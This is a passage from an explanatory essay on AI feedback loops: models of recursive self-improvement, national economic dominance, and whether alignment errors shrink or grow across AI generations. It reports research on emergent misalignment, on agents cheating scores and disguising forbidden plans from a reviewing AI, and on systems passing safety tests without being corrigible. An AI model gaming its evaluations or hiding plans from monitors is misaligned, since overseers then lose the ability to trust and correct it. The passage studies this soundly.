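where k is a constant. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the number of chips is fixed. The research workforce then grows in line with software quality, so the effort added each year is

dX/dt = c · S,

where c is another constant. The first equation means that S always grows r times as fast as X in percentage terms. X grows at the rate (dX/dt)/X, which is c · S/X, and so

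growth rate of S = r · c · S/X.

Growth therefore speeds up when r is above 1, because S rises faster than X. It slows when r is below 1, because X rises faster than S, and is steady when r equals 1, because the two rise at the same rate.

The equations also give the doubling times. Since X is proportional to S^(1/r), the growth rate is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r), so each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones are as follows.

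| r | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17 | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 1,023 years |

With r = 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. That can't happen, so some limit outside the model has to stop the process first. The results change much less abruptly near r = 1. Values of 1.2 and 0.8 are on opposite sides of the dividing line, but their first three doublings would be hard to tell apart in noisy data.

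Suppose that two developers follow the same path under these equations, but one starts six months before the other. With r = 1, the leader's software is always about 1.4 times as good as the follower's. With r = 2, the ratio rises from 1.4 at month 6 to 2.4 at month 30 and 4.9 at month 36, although the follower is still only six months behind. With r = 0.5, it falls from 1.5 to 1.14 over the same period. So with a fixed delay, the ratio grows only when r is above 1. Even then, the follower catches up if the leader reaches a limit first, unless the leader has used the time to shut the follower out.

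### Estimates of r

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. On this basis, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put r at about 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assume that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by two thirds each year, which triples efficiency, and that research effort also triples each year.

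This value is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list studies which estimate that efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models, 2.5 for the largest ones, and 3.5 or 10 when the estimate covers the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples in every case, these figures imply an r of about 0.4, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1 respectively. The published evidence is therefore consistent with almost every outcome in the table above, from a rapid burst to a slow fade.

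The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a sign that research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. If growth in software efficiency did not speed up to match, r would be below 1.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* is more optimistic about the returns to research, saying that historical estimates leave a good chance that r is above 1, though it could be below. By contrast, Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports a model by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

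Their finding makes an explosion less likely, but it doesn't show whether r is above 1. In the equations above, ideas get harder to find at every value of r. A workforce of constant size adds the same effort each year to an ever larger total, so growth slows. For r to be above 1, better software must add researchers quickly enough to make up for this.

### How strong the loop is now

The condition that r must be above 1 applies only if AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, a better AI system raises total research effort by less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and by how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency improves. If the product is above 1, progress keeps speeding up even without more staff or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

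The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models into one score. With r = 1 and the paper's estimate of 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability, research effort has to rise by about 15% for each extra point on the index. For comparison, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than the version before it.

They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

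The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They cite a survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, in which self-reported gains were between 1.4 and 2 times. Putting those numbers into the same calculation gives a gain of 2% to 4% per point, which makes the loop about one seventh to two sevenths as strong as it needs to be.

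In his September 2026 guest post *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and author Ramez Naam gave a similar figure, estimating that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, but no sudden explosion soon, and he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Much of the gap between him and Cunningham and colleagues may therefore depend on how much one trusts engineers' reports about their own productivity.

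An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity had risen from twice to four times its old level during the last four points, the gain over that stretch would have been 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the return is rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of them describe the calibration as very loose and as a first draft.

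### Limits from computing power and experiments

Researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power for the final training of models and the other 90% for experiments and similar work. If a developer had ten times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, many of the researchers might end up waiting for results. The one study that tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce chips was inconclusive.

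A second limit applies if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose building a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need no computing power at all, the other half remains, so overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts for this reason. The loop may sustain itself for a while, then stall until AI can improve the other process.

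AI systems may also run out of easy gains. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples but is good only at those within its reach. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a similar result. In an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 successive improvements had produced a 33-fold speed-up. METR estimated that a further 1% speed-up then took a person about 16 hours. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, started from this point and made only small contributions.

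These limits apply to software alone, and slower feedback loops can loosen them. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the computing power of the leading AI companies has grown by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, and their revenues by a factor of 4 to 5. If robots could do physical work, they could also build more chip factories and robots. An acceleration could happen even if r is below 1, but over 5 to 20 years rather than a few months.

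### What happened inside Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests of AI models cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development. Measuring that requires evidence from inside AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this evidence comes almost entirely from the companies' patchy, voluntary releases.

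In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using internal records such as Slack messages and ratings made by its own models.

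The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come partly from the work that people and Claude do together.

Anthropic's separate test for speed was whether AI had enabled it to make two years of progress in one. In an August risk report, it said it did not believe its models had reached this point. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic invited METR to check, and that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR's best guess was that, by October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

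METR's central estimate therefore contradicts the August assessment, although the lower end of its range does not. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic's threshold seems to have been crossed already. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic acknowledged in November that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025.

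METR is independent of Anthropic, but most of its data came from the company. Capability was measured on Anthropic's internal index, and some of the models used were unreleased. The estimate also covers only tasks that are easy to measure. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. However, METR could rule out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration.

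This evidence weakens one of Naam's arguments, as listed by Noahpinion, that there was no sign yet of faster progress. Naam wrote before METR's report appeared. His argument from diminishing returns still stands, because a doubling of the pace doesn't show that the pace will keep rising. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this distinction precise with a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. Improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. More productive research can speed up progress without changing this number.

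Anthropic's AI could therefore have doubled the speed of research while the loop remained too weak to sustain itself. The evidence for a self-sustaining loop would be stronger if the pace kept rising for several generations of models while the company's staff and chips stayed the same. No one has observed this, and it would be hard to observe because AI companies keep adding staff and chips.

Faster progress on measurable tasks may also not carry over to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow areas such as software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

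### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asks what compounding would do to the balance between countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At present most economies grow roughly exponentially. If two of them have the same growth rate, one that is eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. But if AI and robots could do all mental and physical work, output could pay for more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger. Davidson uses the equation

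Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k · Y₀ · t),

where Y₀ is the country's output at the start and k is the same for every country. The larger Y₀ is, the faster the country grows.

Suppose that two blocs start with 55% and 45% of world output and have no contact with each other. At first the larger one grows only about a fifth faster. By the time it produces 99% of world output, its output has grown 441-fold and the smaller bloc's about 5.4-fold. People in the smaller bloc could then be more than five times richer than before, even though their share of world output has fallen to 1%.

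Davidson then relaxes the assumptions. Countries trade, so the relevant size is that of a trading bloc, not a single country. The United States has about 25% of world output, and the countries that produce the other 75% could band together and outgrow it. To be sure of outgrowing the rest, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

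No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output. In one of Davidson's examples, output temporarily falls to a third of its former level everywhere. But the larger bloc would still be larger, and at such high growth rates it would soon recover. It could also threaten to cut off trade to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

He finds the spread of technology a much more serious objection. Other countries can copy what the leader has to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. Copying is a correcting feedback, and AI may strengthen it. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. New robots would then be built largely outside the United States, by people who could take them apart and learn from them.

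To stop this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. Davidson concludes that a leading country or bloc probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks this effort would most likely come from the United States and its allies, as an extension of their existing limits on AI chip exports. It might also come from a small group that had seized power in a coup. He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

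A reply in the online discussion, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that he overestimates how much would leak. If AI systems did all the sensitive work, no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the project. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the rest if it had a long enough head start and others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. The disagreement is over whether the correcting feedback that has worked between countries would continue once people no longer did the research.

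A lead of this kind might not be permanent, because the leader would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and the others could then catch up. Davidson suggests that space could prevent them from catching up. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is out in space. If a country had 90% of the world economy and claimed space resources in proportion to its output, it could keep its 90% share permanently. A country with 60% could take nearly everything if the first to arrive can exclude the rest, but Davidson leaves open whether that is possible.

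Davidson also thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a company has a monopoly on the best AI for nine months and starts with $1 trillion of factories and machines, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, its factories and machines would have to double in value every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that doubling would take about a year just after such AI arrives, although he later came to think that much faster doubling was more plausible.

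### Extreme speed or concentration is not extreme value

Neither speed nor concentrated power by itself makes the future extremely good or extremely bad, as the example of the dictator showed. Speed can make a disaster more likely because, as Rodriguez notes, each faster generation of AI leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next. But a higher probability of disaster doesn't determine how the other outcomes are distributed.

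Concentration of power makes the future harder to predict, and people can easily mistake this uncertainty for two peaks. Suppose ten blocs each have a tenth of the world's resources, and each puts some share of them to good use, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the blocs choose independently, their good and bad choices partly cancel out, and the world's overall share is between 0.3 and 0.7 about 97% of the time.

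If one bloc outgrows all the others, differences between blocs no longer average out. The world's share is then that bloc's share, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the chance that it is between 0.3 and 0.7 falls to 40%. The forecast is flat and much wider than before. It would have two peaks only if a dominant bloc were likely either to use nearly everything well or to waste nearly everything, which depends on what the bloc wants and whether it can correct its mistakes.

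## Whether errors in AI alignment and public judgement shrink or grow

AI could change how well people correct their mistakes through two feedback loops, either of which could shrink errors or enlarge them. First, companies use AI systems to help build the next ones, so a flaw in one system might spread to its successors, or the system might help people remove the flaw. Second, people may come to rely on AI to find out what is true, and a society with a distorted picture of the world is less likely to notice that something is going wrong.

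### A model of errors that pass between generations

Let e(n) be the distance between the aims of the nth generation of AI systems and the aims people intended, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no match at all. If each generation helps people to build and align the next,

e(n + 1) = g · e(n) + b.

Here each generation inherits g times the previous generation's error, after everyone's efforts to correct it, and adds a new error b. If g is below 1, the error tends towards b/(1 − g), wherever it starts. With g = 0.5 and b = 0.05, it settles at 0.10. If g is above 1, even a small initial error keeps growing. The table shows four cases that start from an error of 0.05.

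| g | b | After 10 generations | After 20 generations | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Stays at 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.45 | Levels off at 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Rises by 0.01 each time |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.31 | Above 1 | Grows until something outside the model stops it |

After ten generations, the case with g = 0.9 looks slightly worse than the one with g = 1.2, although its error is levelling off while the other's is growing faster and faster. An observer could tell them apart only by checking whether the increases were getting smaller or larger. The table also shows that a loop which corrects errors still leaves some behind, because each generation adds new ones. How much value would be lost from a remaining error of 0.10 is a separate question.

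With a constant g, the starting point makes little difference to where the error ends up. Two outcomes become possible if g depends on the error itself, for example because a badly flawed system is less able or less willing to correct its successor. If g = 0.5 + 2e and b = 0.02, the threshold between the two outcomes is 0.20. An error of 0.15 falls to 0.06 in ten generations and then settles at 0.05, while an error of 0.25 passes 1 in the sixth generation. If b doubles to 0.04, the threshold disappears and the error grows from every starting point. Growth from 0.05 is slow at first, taking ten generations to reach 0.16, but the error passes 1 in the twentieth.

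### Christiano's basin of attraction

*Corrigibility* (2017), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives the best-known argument that small errors will shrink. Christiano calls an AI system corrigible, in a broad sense, if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control.

Christiano says that most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If such an agent has a distorted version of what people want, the distortion persists, and further mistakes may add to it. A corrigible agent would prefer to build successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to get better. A range of slightly wrong systems therefore moves towards the right one, and developers only have to get close enough. Christiano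 compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam.

In the model, g is therefore below 1 for any error under some threshold. Christiano also thinks it is easy to get under the threshold. An AI can predict that people want it to turn off when they press the off button, or that they object to lies, without a detailed theory of human values. A more capable system should predict such things better, which would make correction stronger as AI improves.

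He attaches several conditions. The system has to care about what the overseer prefers now. If it instead has its own version of our long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them, a slight difference between its values and ours can make it an adversary. He admits that some small changes could still make a system stop being corrigible, so developers have to design systems whose likely errors are harmless. And a system that learns corrigibility from examples may not be corrigible in situations unlike those examples.

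Another researcher, Max Harms, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, arguing that any other goal gives it a reason to resist correction. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had tested the idea.

### The first system too strong to correct

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the hope that trial and error will keep each generation in check. In an online supplement, *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, they accept that alignment need not be perfect and that a skilled designer could in principle build in some tolerance for error. They also say their concern doesn't depend on how fast AI progresses. They object that researchers can safely study only weak systems, which differ in many critical ways from the first system powerful enough to be a point of no return. An AI that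 behaves well 95% of the time today might behave very differently at that point.

An essay called *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* develops the point with the example of a shipbuilder. The builder can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests soon reveal leaks and drag, and the builder fixes them. After that, the builder can learn nothing more from the tests, and success depends on understanding how the ocean differs from the lake. The author argues that AI developers lack that kind of understanding. If they train a system not to show a fault, they can't tell whether they have removed its cause or taught the system to pass the test. The system may not know either, just as a person can have an ambition that they never think about until it comes within reach.

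The model can represent this by splitting the error into two parts. Suppose the initial error is 0.10, of which tests can detect 0.09, and half of the detectable part passes to each new generation. Tests can't detect the other 0.01, which grows by a fifth per generation. The total error falls to 0.026 by the fourth generation, then rises, passing its original level in the thirteenth. By then the detectable part is close to zero, so the developers' records would show only improvement.

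One reply is that developers can keep testing and retraining the system as conditions change, so that it never faces one big jump. The essay answers that a system able to do research at a human level would probably recognise the tests and could pass them without being corrigible. Others reply that better tools for examining a model's internals would catch some of the hidden faults. The author agrees, but expects these tools to stop helping well before the risk is gone. The author reached this view by imagining how an AI could pass every test and still go wrong, and concedes that the exercise could produce a long list of implausible flaws.

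Christiano had already answered an earlier version of the objection. Yudkowsky had worried that an AI might reconsider its principles once it became more intelligent and draw extreme conclusions from them. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how a system reasons, not to be a principle that it explicitly considers. If so, the system may never reason its way to abandoning corrigibility.

Much of the disagreement is about the value of small steps. Small steps favour Christiano's view because they make each generation similar to the last, so the lessons from one are more likely to apply to the next. But some generation will still be the first that people could not stop if they were wrong about it. Yudkowsky and Soares have a strong case that success with weak systems can't prove g will stay below 1 at that point. That doesn't mean g will rise above 1 then, and researchers can at least use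 experiments on current systems to learn which conditions raise or lower it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a narrow flaw in a model's training can affect its behaviour in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving the finished model extra training on examples of code with security holes. The model then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when asked about things unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on the 48 questions fixed in advance.

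Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, which anyone can download and retrain. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences that did not hint at a harmful answer, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun.

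GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and these were among the largest. Across all the models, the effect increased with size (correlation 0.67), and models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more.

The misalignment appeared late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, when its alignment was still normal. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it completely by stopping early, and the model still learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two, they had to stop when the model had learned 75% and 87% of the task. For GPT-4o, where they could not inspect the intermediate stages, much slower learning removed about three quarters of the misalignment and reduced task performance by about 2%.

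Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong runs that were better aligned and fitted the training data at least as well. The two results are compatible if avoiding misalignment usually requires giving up a little performance on the task. Zhang and colleagues could also partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. So the narrow training may draw on tendencies the model already had.

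These experiments mostly provide evidence about b, because they follow one model through one round of training. A flaw confined to one kind of data can add a lot of new error, though developers can often prevent this if they know what to test for. The experiments don't show whether a misaligned model would pass the problem on to its successor or help people find it.

### Models that learn from themselves

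Some evidence suggests that models can pass traits on to other models. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) cites work by Alex Cloud and colleagues in which a student model picked up a teacher model's traits, such as a preference for owls, from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained open models on their own answers over many rounds, with each updated model becoming the teacher for the next round. The models refused or safely answered all the harmful requests used in training, and the researchers added nothing harmful in itself. Even so, the models became steadily more likely to help with harmful requests. In the condition with the largest effect, one model's rate of compliance with such requests on a standard test rose from 26% to 94%, and another's rose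 from 31% to 97%. Their performance in mathematics and in following instructions held up, so tests of ability alone would not have detected the change.

The loop did not always have this effect. In one control condition, compliance fell or stayed about the same, and training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause misalignment. Within one family, larger models deteriorated more, which is a bad sign for a loop where each generation is more capable than the last.

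The large increases look like a g above 1, but a steady push could also produce them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the same harmless cue in every round, so each round may have added a little new error to an inherited error that was not growing. They hypothesise that the loop amplifies a small initial shift. Their reported results come from the stage of training at which misalignment was greatest, and each round was a small update, not a new generation of AI. Most importantly, nobody tried to correct the models between rounds. The experiment shows that a loop with no correction can go badly wrong from a safe start, but a developer who checked refusals after every round would have seen it happening.

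### AI systems as alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI can supply the missing correction. They chose ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's stated belief at the expense of the truth. For each fault, five AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, apply it to a small open model for about half an hour, and receive a score from a separate program. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

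For all ten faults, the top method improved the model on a further test that the agents never saw. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a method of their own. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

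Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method. The 2.4% excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

In another experiment, which resembles the loop between generations, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model with only part of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65% in an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

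A weaker system can therefore do much of the work of correcting a stronger successor, at least for faults that people already know how to measure. The result does not give a value for g, covers only one generation, and doesn't show how many of Claude Sonnet 5's own flaws ended up in the other model. The agent also optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

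An earlier study comes closer to measuring what a successor inherits. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had a weak model teach a stronger one to judge which of two chat replies was better. A score of 0 meant that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23, leaving 0.77 of the gap. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days with their best method, leaving 0.03.

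If g were really 0.03, inherited errors would almost vanish in a single generation. But the weak teacher's problem was a lack of skill, not bad aims, and scoring required correct answers, which nobody has for the aims of a superhuman system. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance.

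### Errors that pass every check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, think the main danger comes from work that nobody can score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. They argue that people could end up confident in a dangerous system even if the AI systems are not trying to sabotage the work.

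Researchers can't give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results reveal. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make systematic mistakes in these judgements. If developers train AIs to do this research by rewarding human approval, the training will remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The AIs may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

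Mistakes can also be correlated. Suppose someone thinks a new system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds that it is safe rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on a single doubtful assumption, so that they are right or wrong together, they provide no more evidence than one paper, and the chance that the system is unsafe is 33%. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share such assumptions because they share the same training.

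In most fields, later work exposes errors like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, but physicists abandoned the idea because of experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on later work in the same way, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake.

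Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research of this kind. They add that correction may fall behind even where measurement is possible, because some failures might appear only after an AI has worked independently for days, so each test would take much longer than half an hour. Work on capabilities, by contrast, gets quicker feedback. The number of faults corrected per generation could therefore fall as the systems become more powerful.

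Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts research that only an expert can properly judge, having one team hide errors in it, and counting how many a second team finds with AI assistance. This would show what share of the errors passes review, which the experiments on known faults do not measure.

### Feedback loops in collective understanding

The second loop concerns how well a society works out what is true and what to do. In a 2026 essay, Forethought argues that AI could push this ability far above or far below its historical level. AI tools might trace where a claim came from, show how often a speaker has been right, or give everyone access to excellent forecasts. AI might also fill the internet with plausible errors and fake evidence, speed up events until nobody can follow them, and let governments and companies produce propaganda cheaply.

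These possibilities alone would only make the future harder to predict. Forethought expects extreme outcomes because of three reinforcing loops.

People with good information and good reasoning tools are better at recognising which new tools would help them, so people who start with bad ones are more likely to choose badly again. Users might also keep trusting an early AI system after a better one appears.

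AI systems write text that later systems learn from, so inaccurate text now can make future models less accurate. Propaganda could enter the training data in the same way.

The first widely used AI systems shape what people expect from AI, and so what companies can sell. Users may come to prefer whatever they are used to, whether that is careful answers or flattery.

Forethought supports the general idea with historical examples. It cites the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as cases of good reasoning that reinforced itself, and cults that require members to cut contact with sceptical relatives as cases of bad reasoning that did the same. These examples show that such loops exist, but the loops can stay local. Many cults have isolated their members without worsening the reasoning of the society around them.

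The training-data loop is the easiest of the three to test. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, models that learned from their own output for long enough began to produce nonsense, as other researchers had found. But those models received no new outside text, whereas AI companies can add human writing and discard bad data. To measure the real loop, researchers would have to find out how many errors in published AI text survive that filtering and reappear in the next model.

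Several forces work against these feedback loops. Keeping a population misinformed has always taken a lot of human effort, and greater distortions of the truth can provoke more opposition and leave a ruler with fewer people who may be willing to help. Good reasoning also takes effort, and people tend to neglect it when all seems well. People stop trusting bad sources and find new ways to check claims, while liars become subtler as their audience gets harder to fool. Judgement can also only get so good or so bad, because some things are too complex or uncertain for anyone to predict, and people are not infinitely gullible.

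Forethought worries most that AI weakens the first two forces. Automated labour could replace the willing accomplices that propaganda used to need, and people and institutions adapt at human speed while AI changes the information around them much faster. Suppose a distortion in public beliefs would grow by 10% a year if left alone, and people then correct 15% of it each year. The distortion is multiplied by 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 each year, so it halves in about ten years. If AI raises the growth to 40% and people adapt no faster, the distortion instead grows by 19% a year and doubles about every four years.

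This argument holds only if AI speeds up reinforcement more than correction. In the example, if people with AI tools corrected 30% a year instead of 15%, the factor would be 0.98 and the distortion would slowly fade. A reader who commented on the essay thought AI's greatest contribution might be the dull clerical work of tracing sources and checking claims, which is this kind of correction. The reader also noted that fake content can do harm even if nobody believes it, because people who find it too hard to establish the truth may give up and side with their own group.

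Forethought also suggests that the upward and downward loops may differ. In the upward loop, tools that show where a claim came from could help even if liars adapt, because provenance is hard to fake. In the downward loop, people might move into closed bubbles of AI-filtered information faster than employers or governments could respond. The essay leaves open whether the powerful would keep good information for themselves or be misled too, because their own AI systems would learn from the same polluted information.

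Different countries and communities could also end up with different levels of public judgement, which would make the world as a whole less extreme than its parts. That protection depends on contact between them, because people in a misinformed country have a way to correct their errors if they can still hear from a better-informed one. Forethought warns that AI may make such outside sources harder to reach.

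Public judgement also affects alignment. People decide whether the evidence for a new system's safety is good enough, how long to test it and whether to stop. If they are badly informed or rushed, more errors get through to the next generation, and g rises even though the technical methods are as good as before.

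## Why an almost-right future might lose most of its value

In the model of successive AI generations, even a loop that corrected errors could leave an error of 0.10. If value falls in proportion to the error, such a future still achieves about 90% of the best feasible value. Some writers think value falls much faster near the target, so an almost-right future would achieve only a small fraction of the best feasible value. This is a separate claim from saying that such a future could be worse than extinction.

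### A civilisation without boredom

The best-known argument that an almost-right future would lose most of its value is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail.

Yudkowsky's main example is a mind that shares nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would find one highly optimised experience and replay it until the end of time, across all the space it could reach. A second mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third mind makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. He admits that he doesn't know whether this third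 mind is possible.

He thinks some omissions would do less damage. In *In Praise of Boredom* he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top three human qualities, and says that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. But he thinks we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these three.

Yudkowsky argues that evolution happened to give people a desire for novelty for its own sake, and that most possible minds would want novelty only as a means to something else. Such a mind would explore until it found a good option and then repeat it. Even if it were superintelligent, it would not see endless repetition as a mistake, because it would judge its plans by the aims it already had.

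Yudkowsky also says he would welcome an unfamiliar future, even a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand. But he thinks that such a future is something people value, and that it won't come about unless someone aims at it.

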